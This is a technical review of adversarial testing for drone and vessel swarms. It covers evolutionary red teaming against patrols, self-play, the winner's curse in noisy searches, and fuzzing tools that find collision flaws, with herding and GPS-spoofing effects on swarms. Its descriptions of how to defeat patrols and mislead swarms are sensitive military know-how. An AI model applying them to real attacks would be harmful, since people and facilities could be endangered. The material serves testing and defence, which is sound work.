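# Testing Swarm Tactics with Co-evolved and Learned Opponents

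## What swarm tactics are and what an adversarial search does

A swarm is a group of vehicles, such as drones or robots, whose joint behaviour comes mainly from each member following local rules or a shared policy, with no central controller steering each one. A swarm tactic is the pattern that appears when many vehicles run those rules together, such as a ring around a building or a screen of interceptors. Flaws in the pattern can be hard to see in the rules, so designers look for them in simulation. An adversarial search automates part of this work. A computer generates opponents, plays each one against the swarm, keeps the opponents that do the most damage and makes variations on them. By military custom, the friendly side under test is called Blue, and the opposing side that tries to make it fail is called Red.

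### Drones defending a site

*Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies* (Douglas, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a group of Blue drones guarding a fixed site on an open, flat field against a group of Red drones trying to reach it. The attackers start at random points around the site and fly towards it on weaving paths. When a Blue drone and a Red drone touch, both drop out. Blue wins if it removes every attacker before any reaches the site. Every drone can see every other, which favours the defence.

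Each Blue drone follows one of eleven short rules. One rule is to chase an attacker. Others are to head for the point where an attacker will be if it holds its course, circle the site, patrol a zone, or pursue attackers that are near the site and approaching fast. Each rule is a policy, which is anything that turns an agent's observations into actions. A policy can also be a neural network or a long computer program.

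Simple rules can produce elaborate group behaviour. If every defender stays at a set distance from the site and moves away from its nearest neighbour at a slight angle, the group forms a rotating ring, although neither rule specifies one. *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak, 2020) describes a protocol that does this with no leader and no messages between drones.

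Following neighbours has a similar effect on real aircraft. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten quadcopters outdoors, each reacting to only two others. One setting controlled how strongly a drone matched its neighbours' heading, and another controlled how strongly it closed the distance to them. As the first setting was raised, the drones changed abruptly from a loose cloud to an aligned school. In both theory and simulation, the group was most sensitive to an intruder near this transition. The transition occurred at a higher setting in flight than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mostly to a simplified model of the drone.

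Each drone must also choose a target, and the simplest rule is to pick the closest opponent. *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks* (2024) calls this rule "greedy" and contrasts it with an auction, in which each target goes to the closest drone that does not have one yet. The greedy rule needs no communication, but two defenders on the same side of the site will often pick the same attacker. This is a serious drawback in the site defence because a Blue drone is lost when it hits a Red drone, so each defender can make only one interception. In the results of Douglas and colleagues, even the best teams with fewer defenders than attackers won at most 3% of runs. At equal numbers, then, Blue will usually lose the run if a single defender never reaches a target of its own.

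Suppose several defenders share the same nearest attacker while another attacker comes in from the far side, and Blue loses the site. This is a collective weakness, meaning that the group fails although every member works as designed, and inspecting a single drone would not reveal it. The sentry ring also has a collective weakness, because its drones cannot tell a comrade from a stranger. Wolf and colleagues found that intruders could use this to open gaps averaging from about 6% to 23% of the perimeter, depending on the sizes of the two groups.

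Defenders can avoid doubling up by coordinating through the auction, but this requires either perfect communication or perfect knowledge of the whole scene on board every drone. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a version that starts with the most threatening attacker and doubles up only when defenders outnumber attackers. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), several guards may go for one attacker while another has no guard, and each extra guard on the same attacker earns a smaller reward. Allowing extra guards makes sense if the first might miss. Doubling up can therefore be a fault or a useful precaution depending on the conditions, and a designer needs to know which conditions an opponent can bring about.

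### Scripted tests and opponents that adapt

The attackers in the site defence follow a script. Their paths vary at random from run to run, but the attackers neither react to where the defenders go during a run nor drop what failed in the previous one. Douglas and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later work.

This matters because a good defence against a script relies on whatever the script holds constant. The best Blue teams against ten attackers relied mostly on predicting an attacker's position and judging which attacker posed the greatest threat. Both rules make sense against drones that always keep flying towards the site. It is not known whether they would work against attackers that feint or turn away, and the published win rates don't measure this.

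In earlier work, Chipade and Panagou designed a closed formation of defenders that surrounds a group of attackers and herds it to a safe area. The control scheme assumed that the attackers would stay close together, and a test script in which they always do so could never expose the problem with that assumption. *Multi-Swarm Herding* (Chipade and Panagou, 2020) extends the scheme to attackers that split into smaller groups. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) notes more generally that defenders may not know an attacking swarm's tactics beforehand.

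Unfamiliar opponents can lower a strategy's score even if they do not adapt. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared systems that evolve strategies for three-against-three capture the flag at sea. Strategies from one system won 78% of games against the five opponents it had trained on and 34% against five others, all of them fixed, handwritten programs.

A little notation makes the difference between a scripted test and an adversarial one exact. A simulation run is one play of the scenario from start to finish, and a score turns its outcome into a number: in the site defence, 1 if Blue wins and 0 otherwise. Because the starting positions are random, what counts is the average over many runs. Write $V(b, r)$ for Blue's average score when Blue uses policy $b$ and Red uses policy $r$. In a zero-sum game Red's score is always the negative of Blue's, so whatever one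 side gains the other loses. Red's best response to $b$ is then the policy $r$ that makes $V(b, r)$ as small as possible. A scripted test estimates $V(b, r_0)$ for one particular Red, $r_0$, and for any such choice

$$\min_r V(b, r) \le V(b, r_0).$$

Blue's result against the script is therefore an upper limit on its result against the worst possible Red, and the gap between the two can be any size. The same is true of Blue's result against a Red found by a search. No search can try every possible policy, so searches find only approximate best responses, and Blue's true worst-case result may be even lower.

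Averages are reliable only with enough runs. Douglas and colleagues gave each team 128 runs, which leaves a standard error of up to about four percentage points. Li and colleagues found that scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from twenty to forty games (a rank correlation of 0.11).

The other caution is that researchers often assume a zero-sum game for convenience. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), which studies a Blue swarm attacking a defended target, makes this assumption so that the game between the two sides' stored policies can be solved exactly. It lists the assumption as a limitation because real opponents rarely have exactly opposite aims. The assumption can also mislead in the site defence, whose designers gave Red no score because a scripted Red does not need one. If Red were given the negative of Blue's score, it would score as well by loitering out of reach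 until time ran out as by destroying the site.

### How a computer improves a policy

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate policies. It scores each one in simulation, replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones (mutation) and combinations of two strong ones (crossover), and repeats the process. In the site defence, a candidate is a whole team, written as a list that gives each drone a rule, a setting for that rule and a launch point. Douglas and colleagues started from 1,024 random teams and ran 128 generations. With four defenders against four attackers, the best team's win rate rose from 0.29 to 0.88.

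The method needs only a score, so it can work on numbers, rules or program text. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, point out that the designer of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm fixes its measure of fitness in advance. In co-evolution, where both sides improve against each other, a candidate's score depends on which opponents it happened to meet, so any ranking is a noisy estimate.

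Reinforcement learning usually improves a single policy, typically a neural network, by trial and error. The agent observes the situation, acts and receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) applies this to another site defence. Four fixed weapon stations take the place of defending drones, and fifty attackers follow precomputed routes. At each step, the agent sees noisy estimates of the attackers' positions and types and picks a target for each station. The reward is zero unless a drone gets through, in which case the agent receives a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone it hits. After 80 million training steps, the policy allowed less damage on average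 than a handwritten rule.

Either method can work for either side. Optimising Red while Blue stays fixed, or the reverse, is a one-sided search.

Automated red teaming studies began with searches of that kind in combat models. In the early 2000s, *Breaking Blue* (Upton, Johnson and McDonald) used 100,000 simulation runs to evolve the settings of Red agents attacking a fixed structure, while Blue's settings stayed the same. *Red Teaming with Coevolution* (Hingston and Preuss, 2011) let both sides evolve, which produced strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. Reinforcement learning has a similar method called self-play, in which agents train against current or past versions of themselves or against a learning rival. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) traces self-play from checkers and backgammon to Go and StarCraft II, and Jiang applies it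 to swarms by training Blue and Red networks against each other. The newest opponents are programs written by language models. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the reinforcement learning step with a language model that can read the opponents' code before writing each best response as readable code. Li and colleagues turned to this approach after their reinforcement learning policies failed to beat handwritten ones. Their language models rewrote whole strategy files of 500 to 1,700 lines, and the resulting strategy took first place in the hardware round-robin of a 2026 capture-the-flag competition.

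### Finding failures, training Blue and measuring robustness

People run these searches for different purposes, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

A search for failures looks for a Red that beats a fixed Blue, and does not try to improve Blue. It succeeds if it finds one convincing loss. Upton and colleagues meant this kind of search when they wrote of finding ways to "break Blue". They intended the results to help human red teams, who could then judge whether the threat was real.

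Training uses Red to produce a new Blue policy, but beating the training opponent is a poor guide to how well that policy will do against others. Kumar and colleagues show this in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. They used a language model to evolve programs against single opponents. Between them, these programs could defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them defeated only about 28%.

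To measure robustness, researchers hold Blue's policy fixed and usually estimate its exploitability, which is roughly how much it can lose to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

Finding failures does not establish how robust Blue is. A Red that wins shows that Blue has a weakness, but not how many others it has or how much worse the worst of them is. A Blue that has learnt to stop that Red may still lose to others. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence still, because it may have missed them. Searches fell short in this way in the site defence, though on the Blue side. When Douglas and colleagues applied their evolutionary algorithm directly to fifteen defenders against ten attackers, the best team it found won 33% of runs. A staged search, which built large teams out of successful small ones, found a team that won 88%. Stopping at the first result would have meant badly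 underestimating what the defenders could do, and a Red search can fall short in the same way.

Jiang trained one Blue swarm through self-play and another against a scripted Red. To keep measurement separate from training, Jiang then froze both swarms and trained a new Red from scratch against each. At first self-play seemed to have a roughly tenfold advantage in exploitability, but under the original rewards both swarms had learnt to avoid the mission altogether, so the test did not compare tactics for completing it. With corrected rewards, the exploitability gap was 0.24 ± 0.31 for the self-play swarm and −0.39 ± 1.08 for the other (lower is better), which is no detectable difference. The self-play swarm still completed its mission in at most 1% of runs. The new Reds trained for only 80 updates, so a longer search might still find a difference between the two swarms.

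## Searching for an opponent that beats a fixed swarm

The simplest adversarial search keeps Blue fixed and optimises only Red. Upton and colleagues named their version AutoRedTeaming, after the military practice of red teaming, in which people play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. DSO National Laboratories in Singapore built a framework called Automated Red Teaming, and researchers came to use that name for the method in general.

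A frozen Blue keeps the same policy from one run to the next, but its vehicles still react to events. For example, a patrol boat can leave its route to chase an intruder it detects. Most of the Blue forces in these studies are small patrols or columns of vehicles, which are swarms only in a loose sense. The same procedure can be used with larger swarms because the only information it needs about Blue is the results of simulated runs.

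### The search loop, step by step

In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) looked for ways past three Blue boats patrolling a stretch of coast. Two to five unarmed Red boats try to reach land, and Red succeeds if at least one does.

The first step is to encode Red's tactic in a form that a computer can alter. Here each candidate tactic is a short list of numbers. One number sets the Red boats' speed, and most of the others set how strongly each boat moves towards or away from Blue boats and other Red boats. The numbers go into MANA, a combat simulator from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency in which every vehicle follows attractions and repulsions of this kind. The search begins with 20 random lists.

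Next, the program plays each candidate against the Blue patrol 20 times and turns the 20 outcomes into a single score, or fitness. For $n$ Red boats that succeed in a proportion $p$ of runs and lose $c$ boats on average, the fitness is

$$F = n^2 p + (n - c).$$

The term in brackets is the average number of surviving boats. With five boats, certain success is worth 25 points and the survival of all five is worth only 5, so a search using this formula will favour tactics that sacrifice boats to get one ashore. Giving survival more weight would lead to different tactics and might expose different weaknesses in Blue.

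Finally, the algorithm selects the fitter lists and varies them by crossover and mutation, but copies the best list unchanged into the next generation. A search of 50 generations, with 20 candidates per generation and 20 runs per candidate, takes 20,000 runs. The researchers repeated the search 20 times because different random starts can lead to different tactics.

With two Red boats, the search found the tactic of going around the patrol. With three, it found a decoy tactic, in which one boat drew the patrol away while the other two slipped through. The decoy emerged from the attractions and repulsions and was not programmed into the simulator. In 50 further runs, the evolved teams got a boat ashore 95% to 98% of the time.

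### Changing only how Red behaves

AutoRedTeaming encoded Red in much the same way, as settings for simple reactive agents. Upton and colleagues used 25 generations of 80 candidates, ran each candidate 50 times, and took the mean of those runs as its fitness. Their 100,000 runs therefore produced only 2,000 scores. With a fixed computing budget, more runs per candidate make the scores more reliable but leave fewer runs for new tactics.

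They complained that settings alone gave them too little flexibility to generate different attacks. A setting can make Red bolder or keep its members closer together, but it can't add a step that the agents' rules don't already contain, such as waiting for a signal before moving in. They proposed also evolving the agents' structure, as in genetic programming, where the search rewrites programs instead of tuning numbers.

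Even so, settings can matter a good deal. In 2007 Choo, Chua and Tay applied Automated Red Teaming to a fight in a town and improved the Red force's survivability by 27% by changing only its behavioural parameters, not its weapons or numbers. *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming* (Zeng, Decraene and colleagues, 2011) reports that there were eight of these parameters, including the squad's aggressiveness and cohesion. Blue's results against the original Red had therefore depended partly on how that Red behaved.

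An earlier trial of the same framework shows more clearly what testing against a scripted opponent can miss. In *Team 7*, Lee and Ang (2006) tested three designs for a Blue company fighting through a built-up area. Against a hand-set Red, a balanced company of 17 vehicles and an indirect-fire company of 14 each lost about 8.8 vehicles. After a search over 21 Red parameters, the balanced company lost 11.1 and the indirect-fire company 12.1, while Red's losses fell in both cases.

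However, one of the 21 parameters was the stealthiness of some ambushing vehicles, and the search raised it close to its upper limit against every Blue design. The score did not penalize stealth. Some of Red's improvement may have come from vehicles being harder to see, and the results do not separate that effect from the effect of better tactics.

### Evolving routes through an anchorage

In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) evolved more than the simulation's settings. Their framework, CASE, used an evolutionary algorithm to change the routes of Red vessels in MANA, including the number of points on a route. In their scenario, seven Blue vessels, four fast boats on the outside and three heavier ships on the inside, patrol an anchorage where ten commercial ships lie at random positions. Five Red vessels attack, three from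 the north and two from the south.

A candidate specifies where the Red vessels start, one to five intermediate waypoints, and where they finish on the opposite side. It also sets their aggressiveness, cohesiveness and determination to keep to the route. That makes $1.007 \times 10^{28}$ possible candidates. One search scored 20,000 of them, or about two in every $10^{24}$, using 30 runs for each.

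The search aimed to leave as few commercial ships afloat as possible while losing as few Red vessels as possible. These objectives conflict, and the algorithm kept every candidate that no other candidate beat on one objective without doing worse on the other, rather than adding the two into one score. This set, called the Pareto front, can include both a cautious raid and one that sinks more commercial ships but loses more Red vessels.

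The researchers expected elaborate routes, with some vessels luring the patrols away, but 137 of the 139 candidates on the final fronts of six searches used a single intermediate waypoint. One of these attacks destroyed an average of 4.9 of the ten ships and lost one Red vessel. Three of its five vessels stayed out of the anchorage, so they kept Red's losses low but did no damage. One of the two exceptions to the single-waypoint pattern destroyed an average of 8.0 ships and lost 3.1 vessels.

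Decraene and colleagues suspected that the anchorage was too small to reward a longer route. They had already extended the runs, because an earlier time limit stopped vessels before they could finish one. They now enlarged the anchorage, doubled the number of ships, gave Blue more speed and longer patrols, and left Red with a single vessel. This time 43 of the 46 candidates on the fronts used two or more intermediate waypoints. On one route with five, the attacker destroyed 9.3 ships on average and survived 80% of runs by slipping through gaps in the patrol and leaving without a fight. The search therefore found a definite hole in that patrol pattern, but so many features changed at once that the second study doesn't establish which of them made long routes worthwhile.

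### What each encoding rules out

A search can return only what its encoding can express. Waypoints suit gaps in space and timing, like those in the anchorage patrol, but they fix the route before the run starts. The attackers in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* have a similar limit. They cannot observe the guards, and their evasive turns follow a schedule that the simulator sets at launch. A search over such schedules could find well-timed turns, but never a turn in response to an approaching guard. (Swarm fuzzing encodes a disturbance, such as a false position reading, in place of an enemy's tactic.)

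Seemingly harmless limits on Red's parameters can also affect which tactics the search finds. Decraene and colleagues set a minimum for Red's determination to keep its vessels from sitting idle, so waypoints always attracted them. In a similar scenario with twenty ships, Zeng and colleagues let the search change far more of Red's behaviour. They evolved 60 parameters, and 80 in a second study, whereas experts had usually picked fewer than ten of the model's more than 1,000. Some of the resulting Red vessels avoided their own waypoints and headed for the central area, where they destroyed half the ships without any Red losses.

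The researchers had never seen this behaviour with the narrower encodings. It succeeded partly because Blue's sensors in this model reached only a quarter as far as in the 2010 study. But the 2010 search could not have found the tactic, because none of its candidates could steer away from a waypoint.

A wider encoding also makes the search harder. With the same budget of 10,000 candidates, a search over 30 of the 60 parameters did about as well as one over all 60, while searches over only 15 did clearly worse. In these tests, the parameters that kept varying gave better results than the ones that had settled. Zeng and colleagues had expected the important parameters to settle early and the irrelevant ones to keep drifting.

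Programs and neural networks can express reactions. A program can contain a rule, such as turning back when a guard comes close, and people can read it, but its language limits it to certain sensor readings and actions. A network can use everything Red observes, but it usually needs many more runs to train, and the tactic is hard to recover from its weights. Without memory, it also cannot use earlier observations.

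An opponent can do better by observing its target first. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) describes a machine-learned Red that watches a team of patrolling robots for a limited time before it must attack. This Red outperformed realistic baseline attackers in simulation and against data from real patrols.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

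Suppose that 80 Red candidates each have a true win rate of 30%, and that the search tests each one in 50 runs, as Upton and colleagues did. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of the 80 scores will be, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, or about 46%. Over 25 generations there are 2,000 scores, and the highest will usually be above 50%. The designers would then report a Red that wins more often than it loses, even though every candidate's true win rate is 30%.

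Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two parts. It concerns language models that improve themselves, but the algebra applies to any selection from noisy scores. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the real differences and the noise are both normally distributed, the winner's score overstates its true quality by an average of

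$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

In the example, $\kappa_{80}$ is about 2.4. If the real differences are as large as the noise, $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is about 9.2 points. The winner then scores about 22 points above the average candidate, and 11 of those points are due to luck. This error shrinks with more runs per candidate and grows with more candidates.

The effect can account for all of an apparent improvement. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that evolve the written instructions for AI agents. Scores recorded during the search rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but when the researchers tested the same candidates again with more runs, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. The coastal patrol study had a much smaller drop. With five Red boats, its searches reached a fitness close to 30, the formula's maximum, and the chosen tactic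 scored 28.3 in further runs.

The remedy is to rerun the winner on fresh random seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random draws, and to report only the new result. The old seeds would reproduce the same lucky runs. *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* describes a way to choose between finalists with close scores. The method uses the existing data to screen out the clearly inferior candidates and extra runs to compare the rest, with a preset probability of picking the best or one near it. The winner must then be scored again on new seeds, because the extra runs were used to select it.

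Re-testing during the search is a separate choice, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Half a billion simulations* (2015), which fitted a geographical model, used 100 runs per candidate and still used one evaluation in every hundred to re-test old candidates and remove lucky ones. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows mathematically that re-scoring the parent in every generation can harm simple algorithms, because an unlucky new score can let a worse offspring replace a good parent. With or without re-testing during the search, the final winner still needs checking.

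### What a winning Red establishes, and what its absence does not

A Red that still wins on new random seeds gives designers a concrete case in which Blue fails. They can replay it to see where gaps open in the patrol, then change Blue or correct the simulator. Upton and colleagues saw the search as an early step before more detailed simulations, wargames and drills.

A varied set of failures is more useful to designers than many copies of the same one. In *Invoking “ARTeMIS”*, Upton, McDonald and colleagues (2017) describe a later tool that was likewise designed to return a diverse set of solutions. They demonstrated it on Blue's side, where it produced 26 different ways to equip and use surveillance drones protecting a convoy.

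Ranjeet and colleagues kept their evolved pair of Red boats fixed and searched for better settings for the Blue patrol, which cut Red's success rate from 95% to 32%. They warned that a different Red tactic might still defeat the new patrol.

A search that finds no winning Red may have missed one for either of two reasons. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all possible Red policies, $\mathcal{E}$ the ones that the encoding can express, and $\hat r$ the best one that the search found. Blue's true average scores then obey

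$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(b,r) \;\le\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{E}} V(b,r) \;\le\; V(b,\hat r).$$

The first gap comes from the encoding and the second from the search. Lucky scores have the opposite effect, making $\hat r$ look stronger than it is and Blue look weaker. A rerun corrects for the luck, within the statistical limits of a finite number of runs, but doesn't close either gap.

Some failures also lie outside the simulation. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* cautions that its method does not replace a true red-team test of a whole security system, in which attackers can plan for a long time and exploit people, computer networks and physical security.

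A search that levels off does not close the second gap either. All six of the first anchorage searches appeared to converge after trying only two in every $10^{24}$ candidates. Zeng and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms on both versions of their own anchorage problem and compared the quality of the range of trade-offs between damage and Red losses that each one found. The algorithm that came first on one version came last on the other. A team that relied on it alone would have finished the second study overestimating Blue's patrol.

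## Finding weaknesses in the rules that hold a swarm together

The searches against patrols used only the result of each run, not the reasons the Blue boats moved as they did. Tests of a swarm can be more specific because its members constantly react to one another. A typical drone keeps its distance from anything nearby, stays within reach of its neighbours, steers by the positions they report and leaves part of the work to them. An opponent can exploit any of these rules.

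An opponent can exploit a swarm's rules from outside, by flying close enough to make drones dodge or give chase. It can also give one drone false information or take control of it. Researchers have built separate searches for these cases. Many of these searches adapt fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs and checks for failures.

### Intruders that provoke a reaction

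The decoy boat drew the coastal patrol away by provoking pursuit, whereas most later tests provoke avoidance. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) added intruding drones to the simulated missions of four published swarm algorithms. A mission failed if a swarm member hit an obstacle or another member, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time. Collisions with the intruders did not count, so the search had to find faults in how the swarm reacted.

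An ordinary fuzzer keeps an input if it makes the program execute new code. This works poorly for a swarm, because its control program runs much the same code at every time step whatever the drones are doing. Comparing the drones' exact positions would make every run look new, because even two runs of the same test will differ. Jung and colleagues needed a measure between these extremes, and they based it on the counterfactual question of how a drone would have moved if a particular object had not been there.

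Their program first runs the mission with an intruder, which starts at a random place and follows one of four simple behaviours, such as chasing one drone or flying between two. It then repeats the run with one object missing, which may be the intruder, an obstacle or a member of the swarm, and does this for every object in turn. Let $p_d(t)$ be the position of drone $d$ at time $t$ in the full run, and $p_d^{-i}(t)$ its position when object $i$ is missing. The degree of causal contribution of object $i$ is

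$$C_i(d,t) = \frac{\lVert p_d(t) - p_d^{-i}(t)\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert p_d(t) - p_d^{-j}(t)\rVert}.$$

Suppose removing the intruder shifts a drone by three metres, removing an obstacle shifts it by one, and removing anything else makes no difference. The intruder's contribution is then 75% and the obstacle's is 25%. Shifts of three centimetres and one centimetre would give the same percentages, so the measure describes the relative influences on a drone, not how much danger it is in.

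Over a whole mission, these percentages form a set of curves for each drone, and the program compares them with the curves from earlier tests. If the curves are similar to earlier ones, it makes a large change to the next test, with a new starting place and behaviour for the intruder. If they are different enough to count as new, it changes the test only slightly, to explore similar situations. To set the threshold, the researchers ran each mission 100 times without changing anything and measured how much the curves varied.

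After 24 hours on each algorithm, the search had produced 4,684 failed runs. The researchers reduced these to 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 failures. The number of failed runs is a poor guide to the number of flaws, because one root cause in a search-and-rescue algorithm accounted for 1,228 of the failed runs.

Some of the flaws were omissions. Adaptive Swarm, an algorithm that steers a formation around obstacles, had no rule for the leader to avoid its followers, because the developers had assumed that the leader would always fly ahead. In SocraticSwarm, which assigns search tasks by auction, a crashed drone could still win a task, and the others would then wait for it indefinitely.

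Other flaws came from rules that are sensible by themselves. Each drone in Adaptive Swarm adds up a pull towards its destination and a push away from every nearby object, and flies in the resulting direction. When an intruder and a moving obstacle are both close, the sum can point at the obstacle. Jung and colleagues reproduced this with four real drones carrying a load on strings. The leader hit the obstacle and the whole formation came down. Adaptive Swarm also measures its progress by the average position of its members, so the leader can fly on while a follower is stuck behind a wall.

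To test whether causal contribution helped, the researchers removed it, so the search favoured only tests that resembled earlier failures. The full version found about 26% more failures. It also covered 63.5% of the known influence patterns, against 28.5% for the reduced version, but that comparison favours the full version because it searches for new patterns. More convincingly, when the researchers confined the reduced version to the region that the full version had explored, it still missed three root causes, all of which depended on subtle timing.

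Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes and searched again. Each fix removed the flaw it was meant for, but two of the fixes for Adaptive Swarm conflicted until they were retuned. They checked the fixes with the same tool and the same four intruder behaviours, so the fixes may not hold against other intruders.

### Steering the search by how close the swarm is to failing

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, objected to how much computation the repeated runs take. By their count, one test of a mission with 1,400 time steps, 15 drones and four other objects needs 1,400 × 19, or 26,600, extra simulations. They call this growth exponential, but their figure is just the number of steps multiplied by the number of objects, though that is still a lot of computation. They also pointed out that an intruder in the older tool keeps to one behaviour for the whole mission.

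RSFuzz replaces causal contribution with a robustness score, which measures how much margin the swarm has before it breaks one of its own rules. For obstacles, the margin is the drone's distance from the obstacle minus the minimum safe distance, so it is negative when the drone is too close. Similar margins cover speed, acceleration, spacing between neighbours and progress towards the goal. RSFuzz scales the margins, adds them up for each drone and averages the totals over the swarm. At every step it simulates several possible positions for the intruder and chooses the one that lowers the average most.

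It also chooses which drone to disturb, using a measure from network analysis called Katz centrality. The score $x_i$ of drone $i$ is

$$x_i = \alpha \sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j + \beta,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the inverse of the distance between two nearby drones, $\alpha$ controls how quickly influence fades along a chain of neighbours, and $\beta$ gives every drone a minimum score. A drone therefore scores highly if it is close to other drones that score highly. Disturbing such a drone should affect many others.

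Zhou and colleagues ran each tool on 2,000 missions per algorithm. In a smaller set of missions with no intruder, at most 4% failed.

| Algorithm and swarm size | SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, one moving intruder | RSFuzz, intruder that can jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | 1,521 failures, 20 flaws | 1,803 failures, 24 flaws | 1,947 failures, 25 flaws |
| Pietro's search and rescue, 15 drones | 1,691 failures, 5 flaws | 1,961 failures, 7 flaws | 1,994 failures, 9 flaws |
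| Howard's navigation, 6 drones | 583 failures, 2 flaws | 1,047 failures, 4 flaws | 1,319 failures, 7 flaws |

The last column overstates what a single vehicle could do, because that version lets an intruder appear instantly at a new position. The comparison also depends on how faithfully Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the older tool for the search-and-rescue algorithm, for which no code was available.

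The two new components worked much better together than apart. On Adaptive Swarm, random intruders caused 278 failures in 2,000 missions. Choosing the target drone by centrality alone raised this to 373, and choosing the intruder's position by robustness alone raised it to 514. Using both raised it to 1,803.

Yet RSFuzz found none of the three flaws that make Adaptive Swarm stall or slow down. The mission had many obstacles, so the margin for obstacles dominated the score, and drones crashed before delays could develop. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving progress more weight when looking for delays.

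Jung and colleagues had proposed making the drones of Adaptive Swarm react to objects from further away. When Zhou and colleagues tested this fix, the intruders caused fewer failures, but the swarm dodged so early that some missions ran out of time.

### Herding a swarm that avoids its opponents

If an intruder can push one drone off course, a group of intruders may be able to push a whole swarm. This is called herding, because the drones move to avoid the intruders as sheep move to avoid a sheepdog. In two 2026 studies, defenders herd an attacking swarm by exploiting its avoidance rule, but a Blue swarm with the same rule would have the same weakness.

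Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, gave each simulated attacker three tendencies: to move away from defenders, towards the protected site and away from the nearest other attacker. A line of closely spaced defenders therefore acts as a wall. The attackers are 25% faster than the defenders, so instead of chasing them, the defenders form an open arc between them and the site. The attackers fly into the arc because the site lies behind it. The arc then closes into a ring, which moves to a safe area with the attackers inside.

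A learned policy controls this formation through only five numbers, two for its position and one each for its orientation, spacing and opening. The policy receives the attackers' observed positions and velocity, but not the strengths of their three tendencies, which the researchers varied during training.

Three earlier methods usually succeeded against attackers slower than the defenders, but all failed against faster ones. Their defenders closed in too early, and the attackers went around them. The arc succeeded in 97% to 99% of trials, with groups ranging from 15 defenders against 10 attackers to 50 against 20. In a laboratory test with wheeled robots, six defenders herded two attackers to the safe area in 68 seconds.

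These results depend on the assumption that attackers never pass between two defenders who are closer together than a set distance. When Wang and colleagues halved this distance without changing the policy, the success rate fell from 100% to 44%. Moving the defenders closer together to match reduced it further, to 3%, because the shorter line no longer reached around the attackers. Adding two defenders brought it back up to 85%.

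Herding also works only if opponents turn away rather than risk a collision. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* notes that Chipade, Panagou and their co-workers later combined herding risk-averse attackers with intercepting the others.

The same study describes a way in which a model can make herding look far too effective. In its simulation, defenders and attackers can destroy one another, and the acceleration of attacker $i$ includes the repulsion term

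$$\sum_l w_l\, f(d_{il})\, u_{il},$$

where $d_{il}$ is the distance to defender $l$, $u_{il}$ is the direction away from that defender, and $f$ gives the strength of the repulsion. The weight $w_l$ says how much defender $l$ still counts. In the simplest version of the model it is always 1, so defenders that are almost certainly destroyed go on repelling attackers. When the researchers optimised the defenders' paths in this version, the solutions relied on such defenders. They call the effect ghost herding.

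The simple version required 21 defenders against 50 attackers with slightly longer-range weapons. Setting $w_l$ to the defender's probability of survival raised the number to about 52, and switching off the repulsion once that probability fell to 50% raised it to about 65. When the researchers gave the defenders the longer range instead, the two corrected versions required only 37 and 30 defenders, but the simple version still required 21. The fact that its requirement didn't change with the weapons is a strong sign that the ghosts, not the fighting, were protecting the site.

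### How one drone's false position moves its neighbours

An opponent can also make drones swerve without going near them. Many swarms share their members' positions by radio, and each drone works out its next move from what its neighbours report. If one drone has its own position wrong, it sends the error to all the others.

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) study the effects of falsifying one drone's GPS signal. That drone drifts off course. The gap between it and a neighbour steering around an obstacle becomes too wide, so the rule that keeps the group together pulls the neighbour towards the drifting drone. If the obstacle lies in that direction and the pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, the neighbour crashes.

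The drone with the false position can fly on unharmed, which makes the cause hard to trace. Existing detectors may not help, because they usually ignore errors within the normal range for positioning. Such errors seldom endanger a drone flying alone, but they can endanger a group whose members steer by one another.

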